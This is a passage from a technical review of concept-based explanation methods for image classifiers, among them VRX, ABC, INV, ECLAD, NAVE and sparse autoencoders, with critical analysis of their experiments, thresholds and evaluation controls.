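Ge and colleagues tested VRX's diagnoses on 119 images that Xception, a network trained on ImageNet, had misclassified. VRX attributed 5 of the errors to concepts, 6 to their arrangement and 108 to both. The researchers then replaced parts of each image and ran Xception again.

| Change | Still misclassified |
|---|---|
| None | 119 |
| Insert random patches | 117 |
| Replace good concepts with other good ones | 115 |
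| Replace the concepts that VRX identifies as bad | 5 |

In one case, VRX gave a negative score to the wheels of a fire engine that Xception had labelled "ambulance". When the wheels were replaced with higher-scoring ones from another fire engine, Xception's prediction was correct.

Correcting 114 of 119 errors is a strong result, but the controls don't test whether VRX correctly diagnosed their cause. The guided change adds a patch with a high score for the correct class. Random patches add no such evidence, and replacing good concepts adds little to the evidence already there. A better control would insert the same high-scoring patch at a location that VRX hadn't identified. Without it, the experiment shows that more evidence for the correct class corrects the prediction, but doesn't establish whether the faulty wheels caused the error. VRX also rarely distinguished a bad part from a bad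 arrangement, since 108 errors fell into the category "both".

Another experiment used photographs of toy buses, tanks and military vehicles. Each class had 1,000 training photographs in a single pose, which differed between classes, and the test photographs showed every class in all three poses. A ResNet-18 reached only 50% accuracy. For most of the errors, VRX gave the parts positive scores and their arrangement negative ones, which suggested that the unfamiliar poses caused the errors. Adding 450 photographs of military vehicles in all three poses raised accuracy to 60%, while adding 450 in the original pose left it at 50%, so the improvement didn't come from the number of photographs alone. But Ge and colleagues had created the bias themselves, so the test doesn't show whether VRX would help someone find a cause they didn't already know.

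### Patches without a second pass

Meynen, Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Models by Explaining Their Predictions*, also select patches with Grad-CAM, but they don't enlarge the patches and feed them to the network. They object that enlarged patches have sizes and proportions absent from the training data.

Their method places square windows at random on the photograph, adds up the Grad-CAM map inside each, and keeps the window with the highest sum. It then sets the map to zero inside that window and repeats the search. To decide how many patches to keep, it blanks them out of the photograph and stops when the class score changes by less than 0.1 from one step to the next. The network therefore runs again on the photograph with patches blanked out, but never on an isolated patch.

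The method computes a patch's features from the feature maps of the whole image. It enlarges these maps to the size of the image, adds up each channel's activations inside the patch, and lists the strongest channels with the predicted class. An algorithm developed to find items that often occur together in transaction databases then searches these lists for rules such as "channels 92, 274 and 288 imply Siberian husky".

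This avoids both grey padding and distortion. But as in ICE, a channel may respond to something outside the window, which the patch doesn't show. The channels are also the most active ones in the region, which may not be the ones that made Grad-CAM highlight it.

Because the method compares the lists of different classes, it can find channels that several classes share. Two channels of a ResNet-50 responded to similar patterns in Siberian huskies, Alaskan malamutes and two other dog breeds. In VGG-16, one pair of channels linked artichokes, pineapples, sea anemones and bees. ACE and CRAFT analyse one class at a time, so they wouldn't show such a connection directly.

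To test whether the channels matter, Meynen and colleagues set each class's channels to zero, measured the accuracy for that class, and averaged the results over all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They compared their method with an adapted version of one that Oramas, Wang and Tuytelaars published in 2019.

| Channels set to zero | Average number | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 71.59% | 76.13% |
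| Random | 10 | 71.39% | 76.08% |
| Meynen and colleagues, 10 per patch | 10.2 | 45.67% | 68.63% |
| Meynen and colleagues, 5 per patch | 6.8 | 55.17% | 71.11% |
| Method from 2019 | 5.4 | 50.53% | 69.74% |

Removing the chosen channels lowers accuracy far more than removing random ones. The new method produces the largest drop, but in the version that does so, it also removes almost twice as many channels as the older method. With 5 channels per patch, it still removes more channels than the older method but lowers accuracy less. The test therefore supports the new method's choice of channels but does not show that they are better than the older method's.

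### What a class-specific map keeps and loses

A class-specific map is most useful when a photograph contains several objects. Dreyer (2023), in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection*, points out that the strongest activations in a picture of a horse may come from its rider, or from a feature that the network doesn't use for any class. Grad-CAM can exclude both before clustering. It can also keep unexpected evidence, such as the letters SPACE found on the back of metal castings.

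A region that Grad-CAM misses can't become a concept. Grad-CAM can also select pixels that the network doesn't use, an error that Taimeskhanov and colleagues found. This error is a greater concern for CoCoX, whose main study used VGG-16, than for VRX, which used Xception and GoogLeNet, networks that end in global average pooling.

Evidence against the class is lost by design. Suppose that a photograph of a fire engine produces these contributions to the "fire engine" logit in two cells of the last feature maps:

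| Cell | Evidence for | Evidence against | Sum | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Ladder, 3 | None, 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Bottom | Wheel, 2 | White stripe, −3 | −1 | 0 |

Grad-CAM adds up the channels before it removes negative values, so the stripe's negative contribution cancels the wheel's positive one and the heatmap shows neither. A filter like VRX's would blank out the bottom cell, so neither feature could become a concept of "fire engine" from this photograph.

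Comparing classes recovers some of the evidence that Grad-CAM discards. If the stripe counts towards "ambulance", CoCoX can find it among that class's concepts, and VRX can include it in the ambulance graph. Both methods would still miss a feature that lowers one logit without raising any other.

Using gradients to select regions also weakens any later test that uses the same gradients. With global average pooling before the output weights $w$, Grad-CAM favours cells whose activations $a$ have a large $w\cdot a$. If the CAV is the difference between the average activations of selected and random regions, its directional derivative is

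$$w\cdot(\bar a_{\text{selected}}-\bar a_{\text{random}}),$$

which the selection has already made positive. The TCAV score is then 1 whatever the regions show. The CAVs in CoCoX and SPACE come from linear classifiers, and SPACE computes new activations from tiled patches, so the result isn't guaranteed for them, but the bias points the same way. Selecting by activation alone, as ABC does, avoids this circularity and keeps evidence against the class, but lets the rider back in.

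## ABC: cutting patches where the feature maps are active

ABC (Activation-Based Concepts) looks for concepts wherever a network's feature maps are active, whichever class they support. Bianchi and colleagues presented it in 2026 at XAI4CV, a workshop on explainable computer vision. They wanted to avoid crops that cut through something the network recognises as a whole, and crops of things it doesn't respond to. Like the Grad-CAM methods, ABC uses the network itself to find regions, but it selects them with cluster maps instead of gradients. Three of the same researchers had helped develop cluster maps to explain single photographs.

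### Cluster maps

The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 produces 512 feature maps for every photograph, and many of them highlight the same region. In *Interpretable Network Visualizations* (INV), published in 2024, Bianchi and colleagues condense each layer's maps into between 3 and 8:

1. INV computes each map's Grad-CAM weight for the predicted class and drops every map whose weight is zero or negative. An optional threshold also drops maps with small positive weights.
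2. It rescales the remaining maps and compresses them, first with PCA and then with t-SNE, a technique that places similar items close together in a few dimensions.
3. It treats each map as its own cluster and keeps joining the most similar clusters. The silhouette score determines where to stop.
4. It merges the maps of each cluster into a weighted average, the cluster map.

The clustering groups channels that respond in the same place, so a channel for fur and a channel for whiskers may end up in one cluster if both respond to a cat's face. Like a saliency map, a cluster map marks a region without identifying the feature in it.

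If $w_j$ is the Grad-CAM weight of feature map $A^j$, the weight and the map of cluster $C_i$ are

$$w_{C_i}=\sum_{j\in C_i}w_j,\qquad A_{C_i}=\frac{\sum_{j\in C_i}w_jA^j}{w_{C_i}}.$$

The weighted sum of the cluster maps gives the same heatmap as the weighted sum of the feature maps. Bianchi and colleagues conclude that the Grad-CAM map can be recovered from the cluster maps, but this is only approximately true once INV has dropped the maps with negative weights. The difference can be useful, as in the fire engine example, where a white stripe's negative contribution cancelled the wheel's positive one and Grad-CAM showed neither. INV would drop the stripe's map before summing, so the wheel would remain visible.

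Bianchi and colleagues tested INV on a VGG-16 they had trained on ten ImageNet classes, using 50 correctly classified photographs. In the earliest of the nine layers they examined, 52.7% of the feature maps remained after all the thresholds and held 70.2% of the total weight. In the last layer, only 14.6% remained, but they held 78.4% of the weight. Most maps in the last layer therefore contributed little or nothing to the predicted class.

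Each cluster map belongs to one photograph, so INV relied on people to recognise the same feature in other photographs. In an online game, 210 participants saw only the highlighted part of a photograph, guessed the class, and typed in the features that had helped them. Maps with the same label could then count as one feature of the class. For "tench", a freshwater fish, the features included "person", probably because many of the photographs show anglers holding their catch.

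In a survey of 165 people, INV scored 5.82 out of 7 for informativeness, compared with 5.02 for Grad-CAM. The two didn't differ significantly in understandability, usefulness, trustworthiness or satisfaction. The labels also have a weakness, because the network may not recognise a class from the same features people do, as De Santis and Bianchi acknowledge in *A Human-in-the-Loop Approach for Post-hoc Explainability*, the thesis behind INV.

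ABC needs no labels. It cuts a patch from the photograph for each cluster map and uses NMF to group the patches.

### One patch per cluster map

ABC begins with 500 photographs of a class. For each photograph, it collects the feature maps of a chosen layer, discards those that are zero everywhere, and clusters the rest with INV's method. According to Bianchi and colleagues, a cluster map in ABC is the average of its feature maps, with no mention of Grad-CAM weights. ABC then processes each cluster map as follows:

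1. SLIC divides the cluster map into segments at three resolutions. ACE applies SLIC to the photograph, so its segments follow colours. In ABC they follow differences in activation.
2. A mask marks the cells above the map's 95th percentile as active.
3. ABC selects one segment, looking for the largest active area and the highest ratio of active area to total area.
4. It draws a rectangle around the segment and crops the photograph to that rectangle, which can have any proportions.

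With 3 to 8 cluster maps per photograph, a class yields between 1,500 and 4,000 patches.

The percentile fixes the active area at about 5% of the map. In a photograph 224 pixels wide, that is about the area of a 50-by-50-pixel square, whether the object is a distant steeple or a mosque that fills the frame. The patch can be larger, because the segment may extend beyond the active area, but a large segment scores badly on the ratio. ABC may therefore still cut large objects into pieces, one of the faults Bianchi and colleagues find in CRAFT.

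### When the two criteria conflict

The largest active area and the highest ratio don't always occur in the same segment. Suppose that a cluster map has 100 cells, 5 of them active, and that SLIC produces these two candidates at different resolutions:

| Segment | Cells | Active cells | Share of all active cells | Ratio of active to total area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 5 | 100% | 25% |
| B | 5 | 4 | 80% | 80% |

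A has the larger active area, and B has the higher ratio. Bianchi and colleagues name both criteria in the paper but give no rule for choosing between A and B, though their published code must choose somehow.

Neither criterion works alone. Selecting by active area alone would nearly always favor the coarsest segments, while selecting by ratio alone would rank a segment consisting of a single active cell above both A and B. Ranking by active area and using the ratio to break ties would select A. Multiplying the two percentages would give 0.25 for A and 0.64 for B, which would select B.

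Such conflicts are probably common. Segments like A tend to come from low resolutions and segments like B from high ones, so the rule largely determines how much of the scene a patch contains. In a 224-pixel photograph, each cell of this map is about 22 pixels wide. If A is a rectangle of 5 by 4 cells, its patch is 112 by 90 pixels and might show a whole traffic light with some sky. If B is L-shaped, with arms three cells long, its patch is 67 by 67 pixels and might show only the lamps.

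The rectangle also undoes part of the selection. B was selected because 80% of its cells are active. The L-shaped segment has 5 cells, but the rectangle around it has 9, of which 4 or 5 are active, so the share falls to about half.

### From patches to concepts

CRAFT enlarges its crops, and ACE also changes the proportions of its segments. ABC avoids both by using the fully convolutional version of the network, which accepts images of any size. A patch showing a tall, narrow steeple keeps its original proportions and size, so its activations should be closer to those in the whole photograph than an enlarged crop's would be.

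The network's own padding is a different problem, and it affects small patches more than large ones. ABC adds no padding around the patch, but convolutional layers in networks like ResNet-50 surround their input with zeros so that the filters can be applied at the edges. For a whole photograph, 24 of the 49 cells in the last feature map lie on the border. A patch 64 pixels wide produces a map of only 2 by 2 cells, all on the border. Bianchi and colleagues don't measure how much the network's padding changes the activations.

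ABC applies global average pooling to each patch's feature maps and factorises the resulting matrix with NMF, as CRAFT does. The 50 patches with the highest coefficients represent a concept.

The user doesn't have to set an exact number of concepts. ABC runs the factorisation for different numbers, between 7 and 20 in the experiments, and measures the coherence of every concept by the average cosine similarity of its 50 patches. It keeps the factorisation whose concepts have the highest average coherence. Two further steps then reduce the number:

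- ABC discards concepts with a coherence below 0.5.
- It computes a CAV for each remaining concept by subtracting the average activations of 500 random photographs from those of the 50 patches. It can then merge concepts whose CAVs have a cosine similarity above 0.85.

In the experiments, between 4 and 12 concepts per class remained. For "volcano" on VGG-16, ABC discarded a concept with no clear theme and merged two that showed clouds and smoke. For "pineapple" on ResNet50, three concepts of peel had similar CAVs, as did two concepts showing different kinds of leaves. For "traffic light", the two most similar concepts showed the bodies of traffic lights at different zoom levels. ABC doesn't rescale its patches, so it probably produces more duplicates of this kind than a method that does, but merging can remove them.

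ABC averages coherence before the noise cut, which can lead to a worse result than necessary. Suppose one factorisation has seven concepts, six with a coherence of 0.8 and one with 0.3, giving an average of 0.73. Another has eight concepts, each with a coherence of 0.74. ABC chooses the second, although discarding the bad concept from the first would have left six better ones. Averaging after the noise cut would avoid this, but it could favour factorisations with very few usable concepts.

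### What the thresholds mean

Activations after ReLU are never negative, so even unrelated patches can have similar vectors. If the pooled activations were independent and exponentially distributed, two unrelated patches would already have a cosine similarity of about 0.5. Real activations aren't independent, and their distribution differs between networks, so a fixed similarity threshold may be strict for one network and lenient for another.

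The merging threshold has a related problem. ABC compares patches from one class with whole photographs from random classes. Every CAV therefore contains whatever distinguishes crops from whole photographs, and the class from other classes, in addition to the concept itself. Suppose that two concepts have perpendicular directions of length 1, and that both CAVs also contain a shared component of length $s$, perpendicular to both. Their cosine similarity is then

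$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+1},$$

which exceeds 0.85 when $s$ is above about 2.4. ABC would merge the two concepts even though they have nothing in common beyond the shared component. The merger of clouds and smoke looks sensible, so this may happen rarely, but using random patches as the negative examples would remove much of the risk. SPACE does this when it tiles patches from other classes.

ICE and CRAFT use the NMF directions themselves, but Bianchi and colleagues prefer CAVs for ABC because they want a concept to get the same explanation whether ABC found it or a person collected the examples. The CAVs also allow *Visual-TCAV* to score the concepts and show where they are in a photograph. However, ABC's explanations are harder to check than ICE's, because its concept scores don't add up to the logit and there is no remainder to show how much of the prediction they leave unexplained.

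### Fries, power lines and a volcano

Bianchi and colleagues applied ABC to the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, ResNet50 and InceptionV3, all trained on ImageNet. They analysed ten classes, including "church", "daisy" and "oscilloscope". Each class took 20 to 30 minutes, so all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take two to three weeks on the same machine.

For "cheeseburger" on ResNet50, cheese had the highest average importance score over 100 photographs, but salad and fries were also important. Fries aren't part of a cheeseburger, but they often appear beside one, so the network seems to use them as context. An analyst choosing concepts by hand might have left fries out.

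In the most detailed example, VGG-16 had labelled a photograph of a volcano "traffic light". Among the concepts for that class, ABC and Visual-TCAV gave the highest importance to one whose patches showed traffic lights hanging from cables. The concept map placed it on the electricity cables in the photograph. The second concept showed cars on a road, and the map placed it at the bottom of the picture. Both concepts also contributed to "pole", the network's third choice.

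Bianchi and colleagues infer that the network has learned to associate cables and roads with traffic lights, and that the training set may contain too few volcanoes near cities. Their explanation of the error is plausible and more informative than a heatmap covering the cables would be. It could be tested by removing the cables from the photograph and checking whether the label changes. The inference about the training set needs separate evidence, such as a count of volcano photographs with roads or buildings, because the traffic light photographs alone could produce the same associations even if the training set contained many volcanoes near cities.

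ABC finds concepts one class at a time, so the analyst in this example also had to know which class to examine. Explaining the photograph required the concepts of the wrong label, "traffic light". The concepts of "volcano" could have shown which features supported the correct class, but not why the network predicted another one.

### The matching game

Bianchi and colleagues tested whether people can recognise ABC's concepts by comparing them with CRAFT's in an online game. Each question showed one image and three groups of five images, and the player had to choose the group that represented the same concept as the image. Every player answered 20 questions about each method, in random order. A correct answer earned 1 point, but players who were unsure could select two groups and earn half a point if one was right. Guessing gives an average of one third of a point per question with either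 option.

The study had 217 participants, and the researchers excluded one who had scored below chance. Most participants were university students, and 142 of the remaining 216 described themselves as experts in machine learning.

| Participants | ABC | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|
| Experts (142) | 95.32% | 69.35% |
| Others (74) | 94.12% | 69.29% |
| All (216) | 94.91% | 69.33% |

ABC's concepts were clearly easier to match in this game. The difference between the methods was significant ($p\le 0.001$) and hardly depended on expertise.

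The standard deviation of the scores was 28.39 percentage points for CRAFT and 8.65 for ABC. If everyone had the same 69% chance of answering each of the 20 questions correctly, the standard deviation for CRAFT would be only about 10 points. Either some people found CRAFT's concepts far harder than others did, or the 28.39 measures variation between questions. Large differences in difficulty between questions would fit Bianchi and colleagues' observation that some of CRAFT's concepts overlap.

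In the experiment, CRAFT produced its default of 10 concepts per class, and many classes had near-duplicates. A player who sees two similar groups of images may select both or choose the wrong one because of a small detail. ABC merges similar concepts, so players shown its concepts rarely faced this choice.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose players score 95% on ordinary questions and 50% when a wrong group is a near-duplicate of the right one. If each of the 10 concepts has one near-duplicate, and the game draws the two wrong groups at random from the other nine, the duplicate appears in 22% of questions. CRAFT's average would then fall by 10 points, compared with the actual difference of 26. With three near-duplicates per concept, at least one would appear in 58% of questions, and duplicates would account for the entire difference.

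The game's results don't show whether ABC's patches are better than CRAFT's crops, because ABC also filters and merges its concepts. Applying the same filtering and merging to CRAFT's concepts would give a fairer comparison. Running ABC without these steps would show how much they contribute. Bianchi and colleagues report neither experiment, although they mention both random cropping and redundancy as possible reasons for CRAFT's lower score.

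ABC also has an advantage because it optimises for something close to what the game measures, which is whether people find the concepts coherent and distinct. It chooses the number of concepts that makes them most coherent, discards those that are still incoherent, and merges those that are hard to distinguish. The test is only partly circular, since ABC measures similarity in activations while the players judge it by eye. The result is good evidence that concepts that are coherent in the network's activations also look coherent to people, at least for concepts that pass ABC's filters.

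The game doesn't test whether the network uses the concepts. A set of patches showing blue sky would be easy to match even if the sky didn't affect the prediction. De Santis and Bianchi recognised the same limitation in the labels of INV.

### Removing ABC's concepts

Bianchi and colleagues tested fidelity with c-deletion, in which the class logit should fall fastest when the most important concepts are removed first. They used 5,000 ImageNet photographs from the ten classes. To remove a concept, they set to zero the part of the photograph where the concept's map exceeded the 95th percentile. CRAFT's version of the test changes the concept's coefficients inside the network instead of altering the photograph.

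They ran the test in two ways. In the cumulative version, they removed the concepts one after another from the same photograph, and the logits fell for both ABC and CRAFT, steeply at first and then more slowly. In the other version, they removed each concept separately. Each method's top-ranked concept caused the largest fall, and lower-ranked concepts caused smaller ones. On average, ABC's first concept caused a larger fall than CRAFT's, but otherwise the results were similar.

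Removing concepts separately gives stronger evidence for ABC's ranking than removing them cumulatively. In the cumulative test, the curve could flatten because later masks overlap earlier ones or because little of the object is left. In the separate test, every mask covers about 5% of the photograph, so mask size doesn't explain the larger fall for the top concept. But the mask blanks out that 5% even if the concept is barely present.

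The test can't show how much of the fall is due to the loss of the concept. Blanking out part of a photograph creates new edges and shapes, and Balasubramanian and Feizi found that this alone can mislead a ResNet-50. The paper reports no baseline using masks of the same size at random positions. Kumar and Ahuja regard deletion tests as proxies for faithfulness and point out that heatmap methods have done well on such proxies, while later checks revealed serious problems.

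Bianchi and colleagues suggest that ABC's first concept causes a larger fall because it covers the feature more distinctly. CRAFT uses Sobol indices and ABC uses Visual-TCAV, so their concept maps and importance scores also differ, and either difference could explain the larger fall. In the paper's summary, Bianchi and colleagues claim only "comparable fidelity".

If patches from active regions match the network's features better than CRAFT's crops, ABC's explanations should be more faithful. In the experiments, ABC had a clear advantage in how well people could match the concepts, but only a small one in how removing them affected the network. These results support ABC as a way to produce understandable concepts more than they support the claim that it follows the network more closely.

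### Active regions that the class doesn't use

Bianchi and colleagues write that ABC ignores areas that the network doesn't use in its predictions, but this doesn't follow from the method as they describe it. A feature map can be strongly active and still have no effect on a class's logit if its weight for that class is zero.

INV dealt with this by dropping feature maps with non-positive Grad-CAM weights. ABC's description mentions only the removal of maps that are zero everywhere. The claim would be more accurate if ABC also uses INV's weighting along with its clustering, but the paper doesn't state this, and the weighting would make ABC's stated filter mostly redundant. About 85% of the feature maps in the last layer of INV's network failed the thresholds, and many of them were presumably active. ABC's filter would keep all the active ones, which could form their own clusters.

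In a photograph of a horse with a rider, for example, the channels that respond to the rider may form a cluster, and ABC would cut out a patch of the rider. Visual-TCAV can later give "rider" a low importance for "horse", but by then the patch has already influenced the factorisation, and a group of similar patches can occupy one of the 7 to 20 directions. The coherence score may even favour such concepts, because plain sky or grass looks much the same in every photograph, whereas a horse's head varies with its pose.

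The idea of using activations to determine the regions predates ABC. *Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations* (2024) segments images by clustering a classifier's activations, and criticises SLIC for following edges in the photograph. Its segmentation of one photograph, using networks trained on STL-10 (a small dataset of animals and vehicles), didn't separate the person from the rest of the image, while edge-based methods isolated parts of the person. The paper considers this reassuring because STL-10 has no class for people. But a network can use features that have no class of their own, as ACE's results showed for basketball players' jerseys, so the lack of a class is weak evidence that a feature is irrelevant.

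Selecting regions by activation has an advantage over Grad-CAM because it can include features that count against the class. ABC loses most of this advantage when it scores those features, because in networks with more than two classes *Visual-TCAV* gives them an importance close to zero, as it does for irrelevant features. TCAV's directional derivative would keep the sign, and ABC's concepts work with TCAV, so an analyst could use both scores.

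ABC also doesn't check that a patch still produces the response that led to its selection. A cell in the last layer can depend on parts of the photograph far outside the crop. If the network responded to a traffic light partly because of the road below it, its response to the light alone may be weaker. Comparing the patch's activations with those in the original region would reveal such cases, and ABC could then enlarge the crop or discard it.

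### Thresholds, transformers and missing concepts

Bianchi and colleagues acknowledge that they have no systematic way to set the thresholds for discarding and merging concepts, and they chose both by looking at the results. They criticise ICE and CRAFT for relying on visual inspection to set the number of concepts. ABC reduces this inspection but does not eliminate it. Inspecting a few classes to set two thresholds is much quicker than inspecting every class, provided that the thresholds also suit the remaining classes and other networks.

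ABC also works only on layers that produce feature maps, so it can't explain vision transformers, which divide an image into small squares and process them with self-attention. Bianchi and colleagues plan to extend ABC to these models. They also suggest naming the concepts automatically and using them to train concept bottleneck models, which predict recognisable concepts and then derive the class from those predictions.

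Two of ABC's developers, Antonio De Santis and Marco Brambilla, also helped develop a concept bottleneck model, but its concepts come from sparse autoencoders rather than ABC. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) write in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* that methods that cluster activations or patches still struggle to find a complete set of concepts, meaning one sufficient to recover the network's prediction. ABC has no step that looks for missing concepts, so its explanation can omit a feature that is important to the network if the feature appears in few of the 500 photographs or its patches vary too much to pass the coherence test.

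## ECLAD, multi-layer k-means and sparse autoencoders: concepts without patches

Unlike ABC, some methods need no patches because they extract concepts from the activations of whole photographs. ICE uses a single layer and usually one class. ECLAD and related methods combine several layers, and sparse autoencoders learn one large set of concepts for all classes.

### ECLAD: clustering pixels

Posada-Moreno, Surya and Trimpe (2022), in *ECLAD*, describe every pixel by the network's responses to it at several depths:

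1. ECLAD runs each image through the network once and collects the feature maps of several layers.
2. It enlarges every map to the size of the image by interpolating between cells.
3. At each pixel, it joins the activations of all the maps into one vector, the local aggregated descriptor. Layers with 64, 128 and 512 channels would give 704 numbers per pixel.
4. It groups the descriptors from all images and classes with a version of k-means that processes a few images at a time.

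Each cluster centre represents a concept. In a new image, ECLAD assigns every pixel to the concept with the nearest centre, which directly shows where each concept is. ACE instead has to run the network once for every segment.

ECLAD's formula joins the maps without rescaling them, so layers with many channels or large activations contribute more to the distance between pixels. If two pixels differ by 1 in each of 64 channels from an early layer and 512 from a late layer, the late layer accounts for 89% of the squared distance.

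To score importance, ECLAD enlarges and joins the gradients of the class score in the same way. The sensitivity of a pixel is the dot product of its gradients and its activations. ECLAD averages this over all pixels of a concept and compares images of the class with other images:

$$\mathrm{CS}^k_c=\bar s^{\,k}_c(\text{images of class }k)-\bar s^{\,k}_c(\text{other images}).$$

Here $\bar s^{\,k}_c$ is the average sensitivity of class $k$ to concept $c$. A concept's final score is its difference for the class where that difference is largest in absolute value, divided by the largest absolute difference for any concept. Unlike a TCAV score, this score depends on the size of the effect.

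The subtraction removes concepts that influence the class score equally in all images, but it can also hide useful ones. Suppose wheels raise the "car" score by the same amount in pictures of cars and trucks, and the other classes are all animals. The average for other images includes only pixels that belong to the wheel concept, so the animal pictures don't affect it. The difference is zero, although wheels help the network tell cars from animals. Posada-Moreno and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can be impractical with many classes.

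### Letters with a known answer

Photographs aren't labelled with the features that a network uses, so Posada-Moreno and colleagues created six synthetic datasets of characters, with a mask for every element. In the AB dataset, images in one class contain the letter "A", those in the other contain "B", and both classes contain a "+". A network should use the letters and ignore the "+". Another dataset, CO, requires the network to tell "C" from "O", which differ only in the stroke on the right.

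The test matches each concept to the element whose mask is closest, measured by the distance from each pixel in one mask to the nearest pixel in the other. A concept is aligned if it lies close enough to an element that defines a class. The importance correctness is then

$$\mathrm{IC}=\frac{\text{mean}\,|I|\text{ of aligned concepts}-\text{mean}\,|I|\text{ of the others}}{\max|I|},$$

where $I$ is the importance score. The ideal value is 1.

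The researchers compared ECLAD with ACE and ConceptShap, using five network designs with 20 random seeds each. ConceptShap learns a small set of directions that preserve the network's predictions and scores them with Shapley values, a measure from game theory. In a ResNet-34 trained on AB, for example, ECLAD found separate concepts for "A", "B" and "+", and gave the "+" a low score. ACE found "B" and "+" but not "A", and ConceptShap found only "B". ACE also gave high scores to some patches of plain background.

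ECLAD scored higher than the other methods on importance correctness for most combinations of dataset and network. It located concepts about as well as ACE and better than ConceptShap. ACE did better on elements with clear borders, which suit SLIC, while ECLAD did better on less distinct features, like the stroke that distinguishes "C" from "O".

The test assumes that the network learned what its designers intended, but a network can separate two classes by checking for only one letter. If it uses only the "B", the correct scores are 1 for "B" and 0 for "A" and "+". With one concept for each, a method that gave these scores would have an importance correctness of 0.5. A method that wrongly gave "A" a score of 1 would get a perfect result. A network in the *Visual-TCAV* tag experiment did learn to do without one of its three letters, so ConceptShap may have missed "A" because the network didn't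 need it.

Posada-Moreno and colleagues also applied ECLAD to a DenseNet-121 that graded diabetic eye disease. Of the ten concepts ECLAD found, the three most important showed tiny aneurysms (1.0), deposits from leaking vessels (0.8) and thin blood vessels (0.7). These concepts resemble signs that specialists look for, but the researchers identified them by eye, without the masks that made the letter test objective.

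### NAVE: k-means on several layers

*Multi-Depth Concept Extraction for Post-Hoc Vision Encoder Explanation* (Boubekki, Fadel and Mair, 2024) introduces a similar method, NAVE. It enlarges the feature maps only to the size of the shallowest layer it uses, and it usually clusters each class separately before combining the clusters. It also scales each layer's activation vectors to length 1, and scales them down further for layers with many channels, so that no layer dominates.

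NAVE has no importance score. It shows which regions the network distinguishes before the output layer assigns a class, so retraining only the output layer would not change NAVE's maps.

Boubekki and colleagues tested what the clusters contain by training a random forest classifier to predict an image's class from the share of the image in each cluster. They also measured how often the outline of a segment matched a box around an object. The table gives ResNet50 results for classification accuracy on STL-10 and the bird dataset CUB, and for object localisation on the everyday photographs in VOC07.

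| Source of the prediction or segments | STL-10 | CUB | VOC07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network itself | 87.6% | 56.8% | – |
| NAVE, last block of layers | 88.7% | 61.6% | 59.7% |
| NAVE, last two blocks | 89.5% | 66.0% | 63.5% |
| NAVE, last three blocks | 86.2% | 54.6% | 60.5% |
| CRAFT | 88.6% | 57.2% | 30.5% |
| CONE-SHAP | 10.4% | 1.1% | 47.3% |

Adding one shallower block improved every result, but adding another made every result worse. The comparison with other methods is less reliable because the localisation test used whichever segment best fitted the known box, and NAVE divided each image into 5 clusters while CRAFT and CONE-SHAP used 10. Fewer, larger segments make it easier to cover a whole object.

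CONE-SHAP's accuracy was close to chance, which Boubekki and colleagues tentatively attribute to its use of isolated segments. CRAFT learns its concepts from crops and did well, so not all image pieces cause this problem.

NAVE's scaling also seems to lower accuracy somewhat. With the last three blocks, accuracy on STL-10 was 86.2% with the full procedure, 88.2% without any rescaling, and 90.2% with the vectors only scaled to length 1.

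Another experiment used a ResNet50 trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, with a small black box added to every negative image. When a test image contained the box, one cluster spread over an area much larger than the box, while the lungs remained mostly distinct. A network of the same design trained without the boxes didn't show this spread, so wide receptive fields alone don't explain it. Such a cluster could help someone notice an unwanted shortcut, but the published comparison covers only two X-rays.

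### What shallower layers gain and cost

In *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs*, Boubekki and Clemmensen turn the clusters into a classifier and add an importance map. In a network with global average pooling, a class's output weights are a poor substitute for a typical example of the class. In a ResNet34, the average cosine similarity between a class's weights and its images' pooled activations was only about 0.5.

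The researchers replace the weights with k-means centres, using five per class for MNIST (handwritten digits) and STL-10, and ten for CUB. Every position in an image goes to the nearest centre, and the class whose centres collect the most positions wins. These are the test accuracies for the ResNet34:

| Classifier | MNIST | STL-10 | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 99.4% | 86.1% | 79.1% |
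| K-means, last block | 99.4% | 85.5% | 75.2% |
| K-means, last three blocks | 98.5% | 77.9% | 52.8% |

The shallower blocks give more detailed segments, but accuracy on CUB fell by 26 percentage points compared with the original network. This drop is larger than the "slight reduction in predictive performance" described in the paper's abstract.

Some of this loss may come from the voting rule. Each position has one vote, so a patch of sky counts as much as a beak. In the NAVE experiment, a random forest could learn which clusters mattered, and with three blocks it scored only about two points below the network itself. The experiments used different networks, so this comparison is indirect.

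The importance map starts from the last layer. At each position, the score is

$$\mathrm{att}(h,c)=\frac{h\cdot c}{\|c\|^2},$$

where $h$ is the position's activation vector and $c$ holds the class's output weights. This is a class activation map on a different scale. To refine it without gradients, the method enlarges the map to the size of a shallower layer and averages it within each k-means segment found there.

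Suppose two neighbouring cells have scores of 4 and 0, and enlargement turns each into four smaller cells with the same score. If a bird's segment covers three of the 4s and one of the 0s, its average score is 3. The other four cells belong to the background and average 1. The new map follows the bird's outline, but every part of the segment has the same score, so it can't show whether the beak matters more than the wing. Boubekki and Clemmensen use a woodpecker to illustrate the added detail but don't test whether changing the highlighted regions affects the network's prediction.

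### Sparse autoencoders

K-means gives each position only one concept. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes it with several, chosen from a large learned collection called a dictionary. An SAE is a small network with two parts. The encoder converts an activation vector $x$ into concept strengths $z$, and the decoder tries to reconstruct $x$ from them:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

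Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a concept's direction. Training adjusts both parts to minimise

$$\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\|z\|_1,$$

where $\|z\|_1$ is the sum of the strengths. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards using few concepts. A common variant, TopK, replaces the second term with a fixed limit and keeps only the $K$ largest strengths.

For example, an SAE for a layer with two channels might have a dictionary with the directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$. It could reconstruct the activations $(3,4)$ from the first two directions with strengths 3 and 4, or from the third alone with a strength of 5. Both reconstructions are exact, but the penalty is $7\lambda$ for the first and $5\lambda$ for the second, so training favours the single concept.

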